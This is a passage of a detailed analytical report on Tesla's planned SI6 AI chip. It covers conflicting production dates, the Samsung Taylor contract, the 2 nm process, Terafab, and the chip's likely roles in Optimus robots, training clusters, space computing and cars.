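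A late change in the chip's purpose could also delay its design. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) relays The Information's report that Tesla is assessing what changes SI5 and SI6 would need for use in cars, where stricter safety requirements may call for extra safeguards. If Tesla wants those changes in the first version of SI6, it may have to revise parts of the design. It could avoid this by leaving the changes for a later version, or by adding the safeguards to the circuit board instead of the chip.

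### Conflicting dates for SI6

The latest date reported for SI6, 2029 to 2030, comes from the Tom's Hardware article about the roadmap and is almost certainly the journalist's own expectation. 快科技's account of the article gives the date in a comparison with Nvidia's Rubin, which was already shipping, and not among the details of the slide. ServerNews also credits the remark to Tom's Hardware. Neither account gives a reason for the date or mentions a date for SI6 on the slide.

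The second half of 2028 is also a journalist's figure. IT之家 calculated it in June by adding Musk's nine-month cycle to the expected start of SI5 volume production in the second half of 2027. Strictly, that gives April to September 2028. Using Musk's newer date for SI5, the second quarter of 2027, moves the result to January to March 2028 without any news about SI6 itself.

Press reports have also put SI6 production between 2027 and 2029. 2027 is hardly realistic now, because even a tape-out in December 2026 would lead to volume production at the very end of 2027 at the earliest.

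Musk's target for SI6 is the middle of 2028. He described it as a hope in the November 2025 post in which he promised twice SI5's performance. That date fits a tape-out around the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

Some of these dates may refer to different stages. IT之家 and Tom's Hardware could both be right if Samsung began volume production in late 2028 and Tesla sold its first product with SI6 in 2029. A 2030 date for the first product would imply a further delay, unless it refers to passenger cars, which IT之家 expects to get the chip last.

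### SI5's record

SI5 is the best guide to how far Musk's dates for SI6 might slip. Its own dates slipped mainly before the design was finished.

| Date of statement | Expected date for SI5 |
|---|---|
| June 2024, Musk | In about 18 months, around the end of 2025 |
| July 2025, Musk | Volume production around the end of 2026 |
| November 2025, Musk | Samples in 2026, large volumes only in 2027 |
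| June 2026, IT之家 | Volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| December 2026, Musk | Volume production around the second quarter of 2027 |

The expected date slipped by a year between June 2024 and July 2025, and by about another six months by November 2025. It has changed little since.

Musk also called the SI5 design finished too early. He wrote in July 2025 that it had just been completed, then said in November that it was close to tape-out and in January 2026 that it was almost done, while SI6 was at an early stage. The tape-out was announced in April, about nine months after he first called the design complete. A similar claim from him about SI6 would therefore be a weak sign that tape-out is near.

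Musk's planned pace is far faster than Tesla's record. In November 2025 he said the goal was to bring a new chip to volume production every 12 months, and in January he spoke of a nine-month design cycle. These goals are different, because a company with several teams working in parallel can finish a design every nine months even if each one takes years to reach a product. Tesla began installing HW3 in 2019 and SI4 in early 2023, so SI5 will arrive more than four years after its predecessor if Musk's current date holds.

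SI6 can reuse much of SI5's design, so a gap of four years would be too pessimistic. But SI5's history suggests that a date Musk gives before tape-out is more likely to be too early than too late. It can't show how late SI6 will be, because SI5 is only one case and had its own complications, including the removal of several large blocks and the need for two physical versions.

Tesla can also cancel a chip late in its development. AI4.5, the revision of SI4, was supposed to have only about 10% more compute and bandwidth, according to *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026). In July 2026 Musk said production would start around mid-2027, but by December he had reportedly abandoned the chip because it couldn't move data fast enough after Tesla switched it to LPDDR5X.

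SI6 will use a newer version of this memory but may not have the same problem. If AI4.5 kept SI4's 128 data lines, LPDDR5X would have given it at most about 154 GB per second, less than the 192 to 224 estimated for SI4. SI6 could have nine times as many lines. The cancellation is better evidence about Tesla's planning than about SI6's memory, because Musk was still adjusting AI4.5's capacity about ten days before the news that he had dropped it.

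### The Samsung contract

In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a contract worth about $16.5 billion, running until the end of 2033, with a customer it didn't name. Musk then identified the customer as Tesla. He wrote that Samsung's new Texas plant would make SI6, and that the sum was a minimum and actual orders would probably be several times higher.

If a 2 nm wafer costs $20,000, the $16.5 billion contract would buy 825,000 wafers. With 86 working chips per wafer, as in the earlier example, that makes about 70 million chips, or almost 12 million a year from 2028 to 2033. The real number depends on Samsung's price and yield, and on whether the contract also covers SI5 or packaging.

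Tesla can afford the $16.5 billion contract, which comes to about $2 billion a year over its life. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of the third quarter of 2026. It spent $2.76 billion on research and development that quarter, 69% more than a year earlier. But *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that operating income fell 56% while revenue was flat, as spending on AI and Optimus rose. None of this suggests that a shortage of money will delay SI6.

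### The Taylor plant

Samsung started building the Taylor plant in 2022 and planned to open it in 2024 with an older process. It postponed the opening when it couldn't find enough customers, and later switched the plant to 2 nm. The plant had no large customer until the Tesla contract.

SI5 comes first there. In July 2026 a principal engineer at Samsung's contract-manufacturing business wrote on LinkedIn that the SI5 design had reached tape-out and that Taylor would make it with Samsung's newest 2 nm process. Nam reports that the engineer deleted the post after the press picked it up. Wang (2026, *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab*) and Shilov reported the same tape-out on the same day. The three reports may largely depend on that one post, although Nam also cites industry officials. The engineer is a good source for the tape-out, but a weaker one for his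 prediction that the chip would "soon" be in Tesla's products.

Two months later, Samsung had brought forward the start of production at Taylor to make Tesla's chips, according to *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026). This probably refers to the first wafers, not large volumes. A design that reached the factory around July would still be at or before the sample stage in September, and Musk still expects volume production of SI5 in 2027.

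An early start would still help SI6. Because the two chips are so similar, Samsung can find many of the faults in its equipment and process while making SI5. If SI5's yield at Taylor is still poor in late 2027, SI6 will probably be late even if Tesla finishes the design on time.

### From two manufacturers to one

Tesla's choice of manufacturer for SI6 has changed twice:

- **July 2025:** Musk assigned one chip to each company. TSMC would make SI5, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona, and Samsung would make SI6 in Texas.
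- **October and November 2025:** On the October earnings call, he said both companies would make SI5. In November he extended the plan to SI6.
- **April 2026:** He returned to one company per chip, with SI6 at Samsung in Texas and SI6.5 at TSMC in Arizona.

The November 2026 roadmap also names only Samsung for SI6. Musk hasn't explained why he dropped the second version, but an obvious reason is the cost of preparing the same chip for two factories, as Tesla had just done with SI5.

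SI6 depends on a single new plant, in Taylor. If that plant has problems, Tesla would have to wait for SI6.5 or pay for a TSMC version of SI6.

SI6.5 may not be available soon enough to help. TSMC already makes 4 nm chips in Arizona, and in January 2026 it expected its second plant there to start volume production at 3 nm in the second half of 2027. It intends to make 2 nm chips in a third plant, which it originally planned to have running by the end of the decade. TSMC has been trying to speed up its American plants, but production of SI6.5 in Arizona is still unlikely to start before production of SI6 in Texas.

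The same schedule affects SI5. Faisal names TSMC's Arizona site as one source of the chip, but if volume production begins in the second quarter of 2027, the first 3 nm chips will probably come from Taiwan.

### The 2 nm process

Samsung and TSMC both build their 2 nm transistors differently from those in TSMC's 3 nm version of SI5. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, controls the current through another, the channel. In TSMC's 3 nm transistors, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. In the 2 nm transistors, the channel is a stack of flat sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. The gate can then shut off the current more fully, so the chip wastes less energy and can run at a lower voltage.

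The sheets are hard to make. The factory deposits alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and fills the gaps, which are a few nanometres wide, with gate material. Small errors at any of these steps can ruin a chip. Samsung has built transistors of this kind since 2022, starting at 3 nm, but it struggled to get good yields at first.

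Samsung offers or plans several versions of its 2 nm process:

| Version | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| SF2 | First version, used for phone chips |
| SF2P | Higher speed and lower power |
| SF2X | Data-centre processors |
| SF2A | Cars |
| SF2Z | Power supplied from the back of the wafer |

Neither Tesla nor Samsung has said publicly which version SI6 will use, so any specific version given in a report is a guess. Tom's Hardware filed its July report on SI5 under "SF2", but people also use that name for the whole family. The engineer's phrase about the newest process might mean SF2P. Most of the other versions could also be right, since Tesla has talked about using SI6 in cars and data centres as well as robots.

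The choice would make a modest difference. Samsung has said that SF2P is 12% faster than SF2, or uses 25% less power at the same speed. The lower power would be useful in a robot, but neither gain would account for much of an eighty-fold increase.

### Terafab

Terafab is a chip factory that Tesla plans to build in Texas with the rocket company SpaceX, which Musk also runs. In June, IT之家 named the American chipmaker Intel as a third partner. The factory is meant to bring the main steps of chip production together. 凤凰网科技 reports that it would relieve shortages of memory and packaging as well as logic chips, which include processors such as SI6.

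The project involves two sites. In April 2026 Tesla began building a research plant at its car factory near Austin to test manufacturing equipment and processes. It expects to start installing machines there in the first half of 2027. The main factory is planned for Grimes County, and Musk says it will be the largest single building in the world. According to 凤凰网科技, Terafab should produce its first test chips in June 2027 if everything goes well, and reach volume production at the end of 2028. The test chips would presumably come from the research plant.

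The schedule may already have slipped. According to a machine-written summary of a December article by 快科技, volume production was originally planned for the third quarter of 2028, but the project is running late and Musk has admitted it may miss its schedule. Modern Robotics & A.I. writes that Tesla is "still" aiming for late 2028. The two accounts differ by only a few months, and the summary is the weaker source.

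Even the end of 2028 looks optimistic. That is less than three years after work began on the research plant, while Samsung, which has decades of experience, will have needed about five years from starting construction at Taylor to producing SI5 in volume. Musk himself called the pace lightning-fast for a chip factory. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that neither a full construction schedule nor a cost was given at the meeting. According to 苏, Tesla's capital spending in the third quarter was $4.7 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier but well below the $7.5 billion analysts had expected. Some payments for large projects may simply fall due later.

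Tesla has already contracted Samsung to make SI6, so it doesn't need Terafab for the chip. Terafab is also unlikely to make the first SI6 chips, because Musk hoped to tape out the design before Terafab's research plant had started setting up its machines. Terafab could make a version of SI6 later, but that would take another layout and tape-out. It is a more natural fit for SI7, which Musk said in November 2025 would need different factories.

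Musk's reason for building Terafab, he told shareholders, is that today's suppliers can't provide enough chips to produce Optimus on a large scale. The Samsung contract suggests that Tesla would have enough processors at first, since 12 million chips a year would be plenty for the Fremont robot line, which Tesla designed for up to a million robots a year. Memory is more likely to run short. A million robots with one SI6 each would need 144 million GB, and Tesla has already cut the memory of both SI5 and SI6 because of prices and supply. A delay at Terafab could therefore limit how many robots Tesla builds in later years without affecting when Samsung starts making SI6.

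## Robots, training clusters and cars

Tesla plans to put its new chips into Optimus robots and training clusters first, and into cars some years later. Musk described this sequence for SI5 on 22 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. He has said less about SI6. In January 2026 he wrote on X that SI6 would be for Optimus and data centres, and at the December shareholder meeting he mentioned it as a chip that cars might get after SI5.

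Other reports on SI6 are vaguer. In June, an IT之家 article about SI6 gave the same order for Tesla's "new-generation" chips, but Musk may have meant SI5, which was also new then. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) lists self-driving and Optimus as uses of both chips, without giving an order.

| Use | SI5 | SI6 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus | Among the first uses (Musk, November 2026) | Planned (Musk, January 2026) |
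| Data centres | Training clusters among the first uses (Musk, November 2026) | Planned, task not stated (Musk, January 2026) |
| Cars | After some years (Musk, December 2026) | Possibly after SI5 (Musk, December 2026) |
| Space | No report | Listed by IT之家 in June 2026, without a quote from Musk |

### Robots

Musk told shareholders to expect a "very useful" Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. SI5 should have been in volume production for about half a year by then. SI6 would still be months away even if it arrives in mid-2028, as Musk hopes, so the first robots Tesla makes in large numbers should carry SI5.

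凤凰网科技 reports that Tesla began producing robots in Fremont, California, in October 2026. SI5 wasn't in volume production then, so these robots probably use SI4 or early samples of SI5. Musk expects to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, at first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work.

If this schedule slips by a year, SI6 could be ready for much of the early production. Parts supply and reliability are more likely to cause a delay than chips. 肖 (2026) reports in *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人* that a million robots would need about 14 million harmonic reducers (compact gears for the joints), roughly six times the world's current output. According to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), Musk said that a demonstration robot is fairly easy to build, and that the hard part is making one that works reliably for a long time without engineers nearby. The hands are a particular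 problem because, unlike human hands, they can't heal.

A robot needs its main computer on board because it often has to react faster than a remote computer can reliably answer. Suppose a robot's weight is centred a metre above the ground and it starts to tip from a lean of one degree. If its motors don't respond, it will be leaning by about 11 degrees after one second. A data centre can usually reply in a fraction of a second, but a wireless connection sometimes drops out for more than a second. Slower tasks, such as planning a day's work, could still run remotely.

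The on-board computer shares a battery with the motors. The 2022 Optimus prototype had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and used about 500 watts when walking briskly. The production robot may differ, so the times in the table are only a guide. The middle row assumes that SI6 draws twice as much power as an optimised SI5.

| Chip's power draw | Battery life, chip alone | Battery life, chip plus 500 watts for walking |
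|---|---|---|
| 250 watts (SI5, optimised) | 9.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 500 watts (SI6, assumed) | 4.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 800 watts (SI5, heavy load) | 2.9 hours | 1.8 hours |

The walking times are slightly too short, because the 500 watts already include the prototype's own computer. Even so, a robot that walked for a whole eight-hour shift would need 6 kilowatt-hours with the chip at 250 watts and 10.4 at 800 watts. It would have to recharge, swap its battery or carry a much larger one. 快科技 reports that SI5's power draw will depend on the application. A robot will clearly have to stay near the lower end of the range most of the time.

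SI6 could help by doing the same work as SI5 at a slower clock speed. A chip with twice as many arithmetic units needs only half the clock speed to match SI5, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage. If Tesla could lower the voltage by 20%, SI6 would do SI5's work with 36% less power, or about 160 watts instead of 250. The walking robot would then run for 3.5 hours instead of 3.1, a small gain because the motors use most of the power.

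### Training clusters

Training begins like inference, by running the network on a batch of examples. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, again mostly multiply-accumulates. SI5 and SI6 could do both steps, but a chip designed for inference has several disadvantages in training.

One issue for training is the number format. Suppose a chip stores a parameter in steps of 0.01 and each correction adds 0.0001. If the chip rounds to the nearest step every time, the parameter never changes, although a hundred corrections should have moved it by a full step. Training chips avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of each parameter, usually with 32 bits. Tesla hasn't said how fast SI5 or SI6 would be at that precision.

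Memory also limits training. A common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its correction, the precise copy and two running averages. Inference on Tesla's 10-billion-parameter driving network takes 10 GB with 8-bit numbers, but training it would take about 160 GB. That is more than the 96 GB of SI5 or the 144 GB of SI6, even before the chip stores any intermediate results. The chip also has to write those results to memory and read them back, and SI6's estimated memory bandwidth is less than a tenth of that of Nvidia's Rubin.

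The links between chips may be the largest obstacle. When many chips train one network on different examples, they have to average their corrections after every batch. With 10 billion parameters and two bytes per correction, each chip sends about 40 GB per batch. Nvidia's H100, which can send 450 GB per second to its neighbours, would take about 0.09 seconds. A link of 10 GB per second would take four seconds, so chips that finished their arithmetic in one second would be idle three-quarters of the time. Cars and robots don't need such fast links, and Tesla hasn't published link speeds for SI5 or SI6.

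These disadvantages matter less for the many jobs in a training cluster that are inference. A cluster can run the driving software in simulated traffic, for example, or use a large network to label recorded drives. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tesla is building an "Optimus Academy", where robots will practise in simulation as well as in the real world. Each simulated robot needs a network to control it, and SI5 and SI6 are designed to run such networks.

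### Dojo's closure and return

Tesla once planned to use SI6 for training. In August 2025 Musk disbanded the Dojo team and moved all of Tesla's chip development to SI5, SI6 and their successors. Peter Bannon, who led the team and had presented HW3 at Hot Chips, left the company. Musk argued it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two very different designs. He expected the SI chips to be excellent for inference and at least fairly good for training. A few days later he called Dojo 2 a dead end and suggested that Dojo 3 would continue, in a way, as a board with many SI6 chips.

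He reversed the decision in January 2026, saying Tesla would resume work on Dojo 3 because the design of SI5 was in good shape. This suggests that engineers had become available, but it doesn't explain why Tesla needed a separate training chip after all. On the roadmap, Dojo 3 now has the stacked memory that SI6 lacks, so Tesla may have concluded that a chip that was only "fairly good" for training wasn't enough.

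SI6 now has a smaller role in training, which Tesla hasn't defined. Musk still assigned the chip to data centres when he brought Dojo 3 back, so he must have had work in mind for both. SI6 would most likely handle simulation and labelling, and it could also do some training until Dojo 3 is ready. 财联社 reports that Terafab is meant to support Dojo 3 as well as robots and driverless cars, and Terafab won't reach volume production before the end of 2028. If Dojo 3 has to wait for that factory, SI6 should arrive first.

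Tesla can train its networks without SI5 or SI6. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company expects to have 400 megawatts of training infrastructure by the end of 2026, before SI5 enters volume production. Nearly all of it must therefore use chips from other companies. Tesla's Cortex cluster near Austin started with Nvidia processors, and SI6 would have to compete on cost with newer versions of them, because Tesla could buy those instead.

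### Computing in space

Tom's Hardware reported, along with the roadmap, that Tesla plans to use Dojo 3 for computing in space. In a January post, Musk had named Dojo 3 and SI7 for this purpose and assigned SI6 to Optimus and data centres.

Only IT之家 connects SI6 with space. Its June article lists data centres in space among the planned uses, along with robotaxis, private cars and Optimus, but it doesn't quote Musk on this point or name another source, so Musk's own list is better evidence.

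Space is attractive mainly because solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight. Cooling is harder than on the ground because there is no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A radiator panel at 60 °C emits about 630 watts per square metre from each side. An 800-watt chip would therefore need at least 0.6 square metres of two-sided panel, and a large data centre would need many thousands of square metres. Low power consumption would help SI6 here, but the chip would also need protection against radiation, and nobody has reported that it has any.

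### Cars and the case for SI4

Musk doesn't think Tesla's cars need a faster chip yet. IT之家 reports that he told shareholders he was "very confident" SI4 could make them ten times as safe as a human driver, and that he expects them to be 100 times as safe eventually. The driving software has become much more efficient on SI4, and he says the chip still hasn't reached its limit.

The evidence so far doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis are ten times as safe as the average car on American roads. Tesla reports that they have driven 10 million miles without a driver and without injuring anyone, though Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that nobody has audited these figures. About 7.5 people are injured for every 10 million miles driven on American roads. The robotaxis' true rate could be as high as three per 10 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level, even though they injured no one over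 that distance. The record is therefore good evidence that they are at least about 2.5 times as safe as the average, if their routes are equally dangerous. Tesla would need about 40 million miles without an injury to show a factor of ten in this way.

凤凰网科技 also reports Tesla's figures, which put the rate of major accidents in cars whose owners use the driving software at one-ninth of the average. But a person supervises the software in these cars, so the figure doesn't show how safe SI4 would be without supervision. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Ashok Elluswamy expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027.

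Musk nevertheless expects cars to move to SI5 after some years, and perhaps to SI6 and SI7 later. He cited the age of SI4's manufacturing process, not a lack of speed. This changes the meaning of his November reply that "Cars will remain at AI4", which Faisal had taken to mean that cars would never get SI5. If "some years" means 2029 or later, SI6 may already be available and Tesla could skip SI5 in cars.

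Musk also has commercial reasons to say that SI4 is sufficient. Customers who expect a much better computer may put off buying a car, and Tesla needs its first SI5 chips for robots. He would have these reasons whether or not SI4 was sufficient, so they don't show whether he is right.

### The cancellation of SI4.5

SI4.5, the revised SI4 that Musk calls AI4.5, was supposed to fill the gap between SI4 and SI5 in cars. The Information reported on 2 December that Tesla had cancelled it, but the company hasn't confirmed this. If the report is right, SI5 could be the next chip in Tesla's cars.

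SI5 and SI6 aren't ready for that role. Tesla designed them mainly for Optimus and data centres, and according to Faisal's account of the report, they use enough power to reduce a car's driving range. Tesla's engineers are considering simpler versions that use less power, but the company hasn't decided which chip to use or what to change.

The computer's effect on range depends on the car's speed. Two SI5 chips at full load would draw 1,600 watts, which is 1,400 more than a present SI4 computer drawing 200 watts. A car that uses about 150 watt-hours per kilometre at either speed draws 15,000 watts at 100 km/h, so the extra load would reduce its range by about 9%. In town, at an average of 30 km/h, the car draws only 4,500 watts, and its range would fall by about 24%. If each chip drew 250 watts, the losses would be 2% and 6%.

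Even if SI6 runs 80 times as fast as SI4 in a data centre, as the roadmap promises, a lower-power version for cars would probably have a smaller advantage. Tesla could reduce the clock speed or remove some of the accelerators to save power, and either change would lower the peak arithmetic rate.

### Upgrades for owners

Tesla hasn't said whether owners of cars with SI4 will be able to get a newer chip. At the December meeting, somebody asked about paying for an upgrade to SI5. 肖 reports that Musk didn't answer directly and said only that SI4 hadn't reached its limit. 财联社 reports that he told a Cybertruck owner about a possible path from SI4 to SI5, SI6 or even SI7, but gave no method, price or date. He may have been describing future cars, which is how IT之家 understood his remarks.

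An upgrade would also be difficult technically. The wiring and cooling in today's cars are designed for a computer that draws at most about 200 watts, so a full-power SI5 couldn't simply replace it. Tesla would probably need the low-power version it is considering for new cars.

It would also need a lot of chips. Tesla has 1.7 million paying customers for its driving software. If all of them received a computer with two SI5 chips, Tesla would need about 330 million GB of memory and 3.4 million chips, enough for the same number of robots with one chip each. The real number would be lower, since many customers subscribe by the month and some may have older cars, but every upgrade would use chips that Tesla wants for Optimus.

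HW3 is the main reason to doubt assurances about SI4. In April 2019 Musk said that every car Tesla was making had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and that only the software had to improve. In January 2025 he conceded that Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computers of customers who had bought the self-driving package.

Those customers were still waiting for a plan in October 2026. Before Tesla's third-quarter earnings call, shareholders voted on questions for the company, and one about free HW3 upgrades ranked fifth, with 557 votes representing 652,900 shares. Lambert reports that Tesla skipped it and answered several lower-ranked questions. No analyst raised it either. Tesla answered a question about when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars, but didn't say what would happen to owners whose cars have computers that can't run it.

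The case for SI4 is stronger than the one for HW3 was in 2019, because SI4 already drives robotaxis without anyone at the wheel, which HW3 never did. However, HW3 became inadequate because the networks grew, and Tesla's driving network has just grown tenfold. In June, IT之家 reported that the software had already filled SI4's memory. Tesla has since fitted the larger network onto the same chip, but the memory in cars already built is fixed, however efficient the software becomes.
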